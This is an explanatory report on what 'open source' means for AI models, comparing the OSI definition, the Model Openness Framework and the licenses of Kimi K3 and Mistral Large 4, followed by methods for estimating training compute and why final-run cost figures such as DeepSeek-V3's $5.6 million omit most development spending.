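| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: anyone may inspect it while it stays online | Say in full where to get it |
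| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Say in full where to get it |
| Unshareable, such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

The definition's text is weaker. It requires descriptions and lists but does not oblige a developer to provide data from the first class. A developer could satisfy it with a long document full of links, some of which would stop working within a few years. The Initiative acknowledges this problem and hopes communities will develop ways to preserve public data.

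It is also hard to tell whether a description is good enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The only conclusive test is to have such a person try, which for a large model would cost about as much as the original training.

Open Future nevertheless called the Initiative's choice probably the more pragmatic one, since nobody can train a large language model well on openly licensed material alone. It would have preferred another name for systems that meet the definition and kept "open source" for those with open data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported the definition because it avoids disqualifying many otherwise open projects, and said it was working to make open datasets more common. Meta, which described its Llama models as open source, publicly rejected the definition. Llama's license restricts use, and Meta published no information about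 the training data, so the models would not have met the definition whether or not it required open data.

Version 1.0 of the definition was still current more than two years later, when the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) appeared on December 1. At a conference in Amsterdam in 2025, Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, defended the definition as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems, have very different licenses, but both count as open source. The Initiative's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* describes a two-year research post on open-source AI, set up with Duke University. The Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), published in November, reports on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

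### The Model Openness Framework

A yes-or-no definition puts a model with downloadable weights, a detailed technical report and no training code in the same category as one that nobody outside the lab can inspect. The Model Openness Framework, which researchers working with the Linux Foundation published in March 2024, sorts models into three classes instead:

- Class III, "Open Model", covers the architecture, the final weights and documents such as a technical report, a model card and a description of the data.
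- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data itself, the code that prepared it and checkpoints from intermediate stages of training.

The two approaches are related, since a draft of the Initiative's own *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems* takes its components from the framework. But the framework can give credit for releasing training data without requiring everyone to release it, so Open Future thought a tiered standard would be the easiest way to settle the argument.

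The framework does little to distinguish between many of the best-known open-weight models, because they fall below its lowest tier, Class III. Even that class requires open licenses for the components, which excludes models with restrictive licenses. Every class also requires a description of the data. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has downloadable weights and the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but its entry in the European Open Source AI Index records no information on the data for either pretraining or fine-tuning. Based on that entry, it would not qualify for Class III.

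### What the licenses of large models allow

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses, both originally written for software, let anyone use, change and sell the licensed material. The main condition is that copies keep the copyright and license notices, and Apache 2.0 adds some rules about patents. Several of the largest recent models have stricter terms.

K3's license, which Moonshot AI published on Hugging Face, begins much like the MIT license but adds two conditions. One concerns businesses that offer "Model as a Service", which the license defines as giving third parties access to a language model that lets them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data", for instance through a programming interface. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve consecutive months, the company needs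 a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before it can use K3 for any commercial purpose.

This covers more than reselling K3. For example, a large retailer with a cloud subsidiary that hosts other companies' models would need an agreement before putting K3 into its shopping app, even if the subsidiary never offered K3. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the revenue threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

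The other condition requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to people who use K3 through Moonshot AI's own products or its certified partners. Internal use is also exempt, but the license defines it narrowly, as use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to anyone else. A cloud company that had K3 write software for its customers would presumably not be exempt.

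The terms have become stricter. Kimi K2's license of July 2025 was the MIT license with only the display condition added. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot AI no longer describes its license as a modified MIT license, and credits the company for consistently writing "open weight" instead of "open source". On the day the weights came out, seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model hosts. Most charged the same price as Moonshot AI.

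K3 is an open-weight model because anyone can download it, including the large hosting companies that need permission to sell access to it. Some commenters on Hugging Face thought this restriction made even "open weight" too generous, but the term only requires that the weights be available. The license disqualifies K3 as open-source AI, whatever Moonshot AI publishes about its data, because the definition doesn't allow a developer to make some users ask for permission.

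Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on October 29, 2026, under a similar license. In *Mistral Large 4*, Cornelißen (2026) describes the terms as more generous than many people had feared. Companies may use the model internally, build it into their products and pass on copies. But any company that runs a model-hosting business, directly or through an affiliate, needs a license from Mistral for commercial use. Mistral's definition of such a business closely resembles Moonshot AI's, including the exceptions for products with the model built into specific features and for services that only relay requests. The rule has no revenue threshold, so it applies to small startups as well as large cloud providers.

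The table compares the terms. The second row assumes that neither the company nor its affiliates have a hosting business.

| Use | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Kimi K3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model for internal purposes | Free | Free | Free |
| Selling a product with the model built into a feature | Free | Free; very large products must display the name | Free |
| Selling access to the model, with group revenue up to $20 million a year | Free | Free | Needs a license |
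| Selling access to the model, with higher group revenue | Free | Needs an agreement | Needs a license |

The difference between a product and a hosting service isn't always clear. Cornelißen notes that Mistral's license doesn't specify when customers who can write their own prompts have "meaningful control" over the inputs. K3's license has the same gap. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot based on either model can't be sure from the license whether it is offering a product or a hosting service.

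Mistral's wording became more accurate as its license became more restrictive. When Mistral (2025) released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, it wrote of "open-sourcing" its models, and The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* called the model "fully open source" because of the license. Large 3 did not meet the Initiative's definition, since Mistral had provided no information on the data. When it released Large 4's weights, Mistral called the model "fully open-weight".

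Mistral's October 6 announcement of the Large 4 preview used the term "open-weight" six times, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), while the company's documentation listed both the weights and the license as "Coming soon". The announcement also compared Large 4 with "open-source models" and "open-weight" ones in a single sentence, with no sign that Mistral meant different things by the two terms.

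### Models released with their data and code

A few language model developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, its code and checkpoints from various stages of training. The largest version has 32 billion parameters. Earlier in 2025, the Open Source Initiative cited the OLMo project as an example of models trained entirely on open datasets.

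Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. The introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code, evidently referring to Apertus, though it doesn't name the model.

OLMo 3 and Apertus show that a capable language model can meet the definition's requirements, but not that a lab could meet them at the scale of K3, which has 40 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. Size itself doesn't prevent a lab from publishing code or describing data. But a company that has spent a lot on a large model has more to lose by revealing to competitors how it chose its data, and perhaps by giving copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. In 2024, Open Future identified these two concerns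 as the reasons developers were disclosing less about their data.

Mozilla's report also includes an August 2026 analysis of sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the "data recipe" that the Initiative's definition asks for. Fully open models such as OLMo and Apertus do exist, but Mozilla chose the sixteen for their prominence, so the result shows only that such models are rare among those that attract attention.

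Mozilla presents this result a little confusingly. Next to it, the report lists ten points as "the OSI definition", but these come from the older definition of open-source software, which has no requirement about training data. The finding about data recipes makes sense only under the 2024 AI definition. The report is also titled *The State of Open Source AI*, although it explains that it uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it says otherwise. Newspapers also use the term loosely, which is hardly surprising when Mozilla, which supported the 2024 definition, does so in a title.

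Permissive licenses are more common than published data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) uses figures from an earlier edition of Mozilla's report and finds that half of the ten most-used models had licenses the Initiative had approved for software. It adds that these models don't necessarily meet the AI definition. According to the Initiative, users who have only the weights inherit the developer's choices about data without being able to examine them, and they can't fully audit or repair the model.

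### Open-washing and the people who use open models

In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University accuse companies of "open-washing", or marketing models as open source without providing real transparency or public benefit. Liesenfeld and colleagues break openness down into 13 components, including the license, architecture documentation and a data sheet, so that a company can't get credit for all of them by releasing one. The EU's AI Act gives companies a reason to claim the open-source label because it exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

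The charge implies that some people are at risk of being misled, but Lee and colleagues found that one group of open-model users mostly wasn't. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and more than 730,000 comments written on r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read a sample of well over a hundred heavily discussed posts on relevant topics, along with the comments. One researcher did all the coding and discussed the interpretations with the rest of the team.

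Forum members who wanted to preserve the traditional meaning of "open source" disagreed about what it requires of a model. Some insisted that the model must come with everything needed to rebuild it, including code and data. Others argued that code for running the model is enough and users can bring their own weights, because software licenses have never required developers to open up every icon and image that comes with a program.

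A group that Lee and colleagues call pragmatists cared less about the term. They knew that Meta and other companies were withholding data and code, and that the licenses had restrictions. But hardly anyone on the forum could afford to retrain a large model, and one member called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with the weights. Members also noted that the commercial limits in the licenses were far above anything an individual or a typical business would reach. Some complained that critics were ungrateful for what they had received for free.

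These users valued control. With the weights on their own machines, they could keep data private, and no company could break their software by suddenly changing the model. One used a model in therapy work, where patients' data had to stay private. Another calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Open weights provide these benefits even if the developer discloses nothing about the training data.

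Lee and colleagues conclude that people should use the term "open-washing" more precisely, because users who know what is missing from a release may still have good reasons to want the rest. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses open-weight releases as worthless, but it doesn't fully answer Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, because active members of a specialist forum are among the people least likely to be fooled by a label. A lawmaker drafting an exemption, or a reader of the *People's Daily*, is less likely to know that "open source" may refer to a model whose data and training code nobody outside the company has seen.

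The study also ended before the releases of K3 and Large 4, and the forum's relaxed view of licenses fits those models less well. In 2024, many members could run a popular open-weight model at home, so restrictions on large companies hardly affected them. K3 needs dozens of accelerators, so most people who want to use it have to go through a hosting company, and large companies need Moonshot AI's agreement to host it.

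## How is training compute calculated from what a lab reports?

Many labs that publish a model's weights don't state how much computation they used to train it. Outsiders can often estimate it from other figures in the release documents. One method uses the number of active parameters and training tokens. The other uses the number and type of chips and how long they ran.

Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI models, explains both methods in *Estimation* and uses them to fill in figures that labs leave out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same two formulas, because EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Both methods are normally used for the training that produced the released weights. That training accounts for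 a minority of labs' spending on research computing, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

### Six operations per parameter per token

If N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training, the compute C is approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from three rounds of multiplication. Take a matrix of weights W that turns a list of numbers x into another list y:

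1. In the forward pass, the model computes y = Wx, which takes two FLOP per weight.
2. The training software then works backward from the loss. To find out how a change in each weight would affect the loss, it multiplies the effect of each number in y by each number in x and adds the result to a running total for the batch. That takes another two FLOP per weight.
3. The layer before this one produced x, so the software also needs to know how a change in x would affect the loss. It multiplies by W again, in the other direction, for two more.

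Training updates the weights only once per batch. Kimi K2's batches contained 67 million tokens each, so the update adds very little compute per token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts not selected for a token take no part in these steps, so N must be the number of active parameters. The European Commission writes the formula with total parameters because it had dense models in mind. Applying that version to Kimi K2 gives 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 32 times too high.

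The correct calculation for K2 uses its 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The *Kimi K2* report also describes two short stages at the end of pretraining, which total 460 billion tokens. If the 15.5 trillion doesn't include these tokens, they add about 3%.

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's dense model from 2024, makes a useful comparison because Meta trained it on almost the same number of tokens, 15.6 trillion:

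6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's paper gives the same figure, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a database of large models. Llama has less than half as many total parameters as K2 but needed about thirteen times as much compute, because every token used all of Llama's parameters.

The table applies the formula to these and some other open-weight models. The 2024 models are there for comparison. The token counts for Qwen2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 come from Epoch AI.

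| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 2024 | 73B | 73B | 7T | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 340B | 340B | 9T | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671B | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04T | 32.6B | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
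| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2026 | 284B | 13B | more than 32T | at least 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | more than 32T | at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen2-72B took about as much compute as Kimi K2, which has fourteen times as many parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro would cross the EU threshold at 34 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek reports only "more than 32 trillion", so the formula isn't enough to determine whether the model exceeds the threshold.

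### What the formula leaves out

**Attention.** The formula omits attention's comparisons between tokens, which involve no weights. For each earlier token, an attention head that works with lists of 128 numbers needs about 256 FLOP for the comparison and another 256 to use the result. K2 has 64 heads in each of its 61 layers. Moonshot AI did most of the training on stretches of 4,096 tokens, in which a token has about 2,048 others before it on average. If K2's heads are of this size, attention adds

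512 × 64 × 61 × 2,048 ≈ 4.1 billion FLOP

per token in the forward pass. The weights need 65 billion, so the formula misses about 6%.

Longer texts make the error much larger. According to an independent reimplementation of Moonshot AI's design, K3's pretraining went through four stages, with texts of up to 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and finally one million tokens. K3 limits the extra computation by using a different kind of attention in 69 of its 93 layers. codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that these layers need the same amount of computation for the millionth token as for the tenth. In the other 24 layers, the computation per token still grows with the length of the text. By the same calculation as for K2, those 24 layers add about 2% at 8,000 tokens, but at one million they need three times as much computation as all the weights together. The total error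 for K3 therefore depends on how many of its training tokens came in the later stages.

Under the Commission's guidelines, attention is small enough to ignore if a dense model has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. This test is wrong. For an input of a million tokens, the threshold is about 83,000 parameters, which every large language model far exceeds. The 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites instead compares one twelfth of the input with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. By that test, attention can be ignored for a conventional model with a width of 7,168 only if its texts are much shorter than 86,000 tokens.

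In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the lab rewards the good ones. Writing a token takes two FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another six, so the lab uses about eight FLOP per active parameter for each token it trains on and two for each token it discards, plus the compute for scoring. The pretraining token count doesn't include these tokens.

For K3, every trillion tokens that the model generated and then trained on would add about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI trained nine teacher models in this stage, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into a single model. It also created 51.2 million virtual machines for agents to work in during training and evaluation. Nobody can convert these figures into FLOP without knowing how many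 tokens the models produced.

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory. A lab can delete them and compute them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the factor from six to eight. For K2, Moonshot AI repeated only parts of it, mainly steps that need little computation but a lot of memory. The Commission tells developers to leave recomputation out of their totals, which makes sense because the model learns nothing extra from it. Recomputation still takes time on the chips, so it increases GPU-hours.

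Repeated data does count toward D, because the model learns from it. D is the number of tokens processed, so a text that the model is trained on four times counts four times. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset as D would underestimate the training compute by a factor of 164.

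These errors are modest for pretraining on short texts. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and a lab that knows its own token counts should easily meet that standard.

### Chips, hours and utilization

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran gives GPU-hours, which some labs report directly. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations a chip can perform per second, and utilization is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50%.

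Because labs seldom report utilization, Epoch prefers to count operations when it can. An example in the Commission's guidelines shows how the hardware method can go wrong. The Commission estimates that a language model with one billion parameters used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and an assumed 50% utilization. Under the operation-counting method, that much compute would correspond to 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest amount in any of the Commission's other examples. Either utilization was well below 50% or the chips spent much of the time on something else, such as running a larger model for the small one to learn from.

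DeepSeek-V3 is a better test, because in 2024 DeepSeek published enough to use both methods. It reported about 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower connections to other chips but the same peak speed, 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed

2.66 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

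With utilization of 30 to 50%, the estimate is 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴. The first method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is inside that range and implies a utilization of 35%. Comparing the two results is a check on DeepSeek's figures. If the company had claimed 40 trillion tokens with the same GPU-hours, its chips would have needed to run at an implausible 94% of their peak.

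DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Utilization was only about 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. Someone who used that peak and assumed the usual 30 to 50% utilization would have overestimated the compute by a factor of about two or three. Epoch and the Commission both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the number format affects only the estimate of speed.

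### Mistral Large 4

For Mistral Large 4, Franzen reports 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs and a training time of roughly two months. That is enough for an estimate with these assumptions:

- The run lasted 60 days, which makes 5.76 million GPU-hours.
- All 4,000 chips worked on it the whole time.
- Each chip has a peak speed of 2,500 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it applies only when half the weights in a matrix are zero.
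- Utilization was between 30 and 50%.

At full speed the chips would have performed 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate is about 30% to 50% of that, or 1.6 to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's 35% would give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

"Roughly two months" could mean 50 days or 70, and utilization could have been lower than usual on a fairly new type of chip. The total falls to 0.9 × 10²⁵ with 50 days and 20% utilization, and rises to 3.0 × 10²⁵ with 70 days and 50%. Training with 8-bit numbers could raise the total further if Mistral made better use of the extra speed than DeepSeek did.

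The first method can also check this estimate. Large 4 has about 49 billion active parameters, so 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to train it on about 62 trillion tokens, nearly twice the minimum of 32 trillion that DeepSeek reported for its V4 models. Mistral may have used that much text, but it seems more likely that utilization was lower or that some of the two months went to reinforcement learning. A run on 36 trillion tokens would have needed only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to a utilization of 20%.

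The lower half of the range is therefore more plausible than the upper half. Training Large 4 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, since utilization would have to be below 19% for the total to be lower, but the margin is too small to be sure. Mistral also planned to continue reinforcement learning after the October preview, and any compute it used then would add to this estimate.

Mistral gave a training time for Large 4. For its predecessor, Large 3, it reported 3,000 H200 GPUs but no training time, so this calculation can't be done for that model.

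### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's model card for K3 gives the active parameter count but not the training token count, GPU-hours or total compute. The technical report's abstract also omits these figures, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a summary of the 47-page report, gives no token count.

Even so, the active count is enough to work out how many tokens would take K3 over the EU threshold:

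10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot AI trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training K3 on the same number would take 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the 10²⁵ threshold, not counting attention or reinforcement learning. About 400 billion tokens of reinforcement learning would make up the difference.

K3 is also unlikely to have had so little training data. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI produced K2's successor, K2.5, by continuing K2's training with about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. That brought the total to more than 30 trillion. If K3 was trained on 32 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek's V4 models, its pretraining would have taken about 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. K3 is almost certainly above the threshold, but without a token count nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

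### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch's database covers more than 3,700 models, and its most recent update was on November 24, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In the data for a 2026 comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI gives these estimates for some widely used open-weight models:

| Model | Developer | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
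| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (July 2025) | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | DeepSeek | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |

The estimates are close together, even though OpenAI's model has about a ninth as many parameters as the Kimi models.

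Epoch's figure for K2.5 is easy to reproduce. Epoch includes the training of any earlier model that a developer built on, so the total is K2's 15.5 trillion tokens plus the further 15 trillion for K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, the formula gives 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is slightly more than Epoch's figure, which therefore leaves no room for reinforcement learning. Epoch's estimate for K2 Thinking, a reasoning model based on K2, is 40% above K2's pretraining compute, presumably because it includes some allowance for later training, so the K2.5 and K2 Thinking estimates may not cover the same stages of training.

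Epoch's confidence labels stand for 90% intervals. "Confident" means the true value should be within a factor of three of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of ten, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Taken literally, K2.5's label means its compute could be anywhere from 5.8 × 10²³ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower end is impossible if Moonshot AI's figures are right, because K2's pretraining alone took five times as much. Each label reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain. The labels are too coarse to use as error bars for a single model, but they are a good reason not to read anything into the order of the models in the table.

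Epoch AI left the compute blank for several newer open-weight models in the same data, including Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5. An older Epoch list, from around mid-2025, has 33 models that Epoch thought had reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Most were closed, but the list includes Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B, with the same compute figures that the formula gives.

For some of the closed models on that list, Epoch had neither token counts nor hardware details, so it estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to score, using models with known compute, and read off how much compute a model with a given score would have needed. The final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴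 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

This method would work poorly for K3. Labs keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so curves based on older models give estimates that are too high for newer ones. Epoch declined to use such curves for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason, and it excluded reasoning models. If K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, a curve fitted to models of K2's generation would overestimate K3's compute by about the same factor.

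## What does a figure for the final training run leave out?

A lab that gives a figure for a model's compute, GPU-hours or cost usually means the final training run, the one that produced the released weights. By then it has often spent several times as much on other computation. Development compute includes the final run and all of this other work, mainly:

- experiments, often on smaller models, to choose the architecture, data and training settings
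- runs that failed, or that produced a model the lab never released
- the use of other models to write training text
- the training of teacher models, whose behavior the released model learns to copy

Reinforcement learning and the training of any earlier model the lab built on also shaped the released weights. Both belong in the model's total, but published figures often omit at least one of them.

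### Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI trained K2.5 from a nearly finished copy of K2, so counting only the 15 trillion new tokens would miss about half the compute. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a further stage on long texts and videos used about 700 billion tokens, adding roughly 5% to the new training.

The same report describes some of the experiments. To decide when to mix images with text, Moonshot AI compared three schedules with the same total number of tokens. One used 10% image data from the start, another used 20% from the halfway point, and the third used 50% for the last fifth of training. The first did best on five of six groups of tests, so K2.5 was trained on both from the start. The company also tried fine-tuning on images and text together, which worked much worse than fine-tuning on text alone. An estimate based on K2.5's token count leaves out the compute used for all these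 experiments.

Nor is the compute behind the fine-tuning data. K2, K2 Thinking and several unreleased expert models wrote candidate answers for K2.5 to learn from.

K3 relied even more on other models. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, which summarizes the technical report, explains how Moonshot AI combined the nine teachers into one model. K3 writes an answer, and the software picks the teacher for that kind of task and effort level. For each token, the reward is

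r = log(p_teacher / p_K3)

limited to a fixed range, where the two p's are the probabilities that the teacher and K3 gave to that token. K3 therefore learns to favor the tokens its teacher would have favored. If the teachers are the same size as K3, each check takes another 208 billion FLOP per token, on top of the compute for training the teachers. The nine probably didn't all cost the same, because Moonshot AI trained versions with a large token budget first and then tightened the budget to get the more economical ones.

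The number of virtual machines for K3's agents, 51.2 million, is a poor measure of compute because each machine can spend up to 98% of its lifetime waiting for the model to respond.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million claim

The best-known cost figure for an open-weight model comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in December of that year. DeepSeek broke it down like this:

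| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid for its chips. Below the table, the company stated that the total left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a system to see how much it matters. The total, including its 5,000 hours of post-training, also omits the training of an internal version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, which the company used to write some of V3's fine-tuning data.

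The $5.576 million figure is credible for the final run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's dimensions that V3 needed about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is close to the reported number. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computation.

Accounts of the V3 figure soon left out the exclusions. Shortly after the release, Willison concluded in *deepseek v3* that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, and many news reports treated the V3 figure as the cost of R1, or as the cost of catching up with American labs. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from February, puts V3's cost at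 one-fiftieth that of comparable models and doesn't mention the exclusions.

That ratio implies a cost of about $280 million for the other models. Comparing only the final runs gives a smaller gap. Willison notes that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3. At $2 an hour, those hours would cost about $62 million. DeepSeek's efficiency was still remarkable, since V3 was generally the stronger model.

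*How DeepSeek Did It* lists salaries, data collection and labeling, failed runs and other research among the costs missing from DeepSeek's figure. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* argues that the numbers people were citing were "not yet true". Nathan Lambert, the researcher who wrote it, later added that he was referring mostly to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had been open about the exclusions. He guessed that experiments for pretraining had used two to four times as much compute as the reported run, and that a year of operating DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million.

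In a January 2025 analysis covered by Heise's *DeepSeek*, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The $5.6 million figure doesn't cover all of the company's costs, but the $1.6 billion can't all be assigned to V3, because the servers last for years and DeepSeek uses them to train many models and to run its chatbot. SemiAnalysis also thought that DeepSeek shared the servers with its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer.

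DeepSeek published the cost of R1's reasoning training in September 2025, in a paper on the model in *Nature*. The total was 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Of this, $202,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental version trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning, $10,000 to creating fine-tuning data and $82,000 to R1 itself. Reuters reported in a headline that DeepSeek's hit model had cost just $294,000 to train. But R1 started from V3's base model, so V3's published figure has to be added, which brings the total to nearly $5.9 million. That total still omits the earlier experiments, some of which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips.

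The cost of MiniMax's M1 depends heavily on whether the starting model is counted. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives a cost of $0.53 million for M1's reinforcement learning, which used 512 chips for three weeks. Before that, MiniMax had trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The model has 46 billion active parameters, so this earlier training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If MiniMax's chips were as productive as DeepSeek's, it would have cost around $3.3 million, six times as much as the reinforcement learning. That estimate excludes the cost of originally training the existing model.

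### How much larger is development compute?

The best evidence comes from Epoch AI, which compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Epoch used its own earlier estimate of the company's 2024 spending.

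| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

If these companies are typical, labs spend roughly four to ten times as much on R&D compute as on final runs.

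Neither Chinese company disclosed what its final runs cost, so Epoch converted the compute of each released model into GPU-hours and multiplied by a rental price. It assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour and, for pretraining, a utilization of 15 to 35%. It repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges to estimate the uncertainty. Since companies pay for a model's training some months before its release, Epoch matched each spending period with models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, these were the models released in 2025.

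Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Epoch estimated its training cost at $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low, because total spending still includes the research on those models. The analysis also gives two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The same training costs more at lower utilization, so the choice of range affects the shares.

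Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing services bought from other companies. If Z.ai also did a lot of research on its own hardware, the true share for final training runs is below 12.3%.

A final run's share of spending can also differ from its share of FLOP. Chips that run experiments are idle more often than chips in a large training run, because jobs crash or researchers stop to look at results. If Z.ai's other research had half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs, which took 12.3% of the money, would account for 22% of the FLOP.

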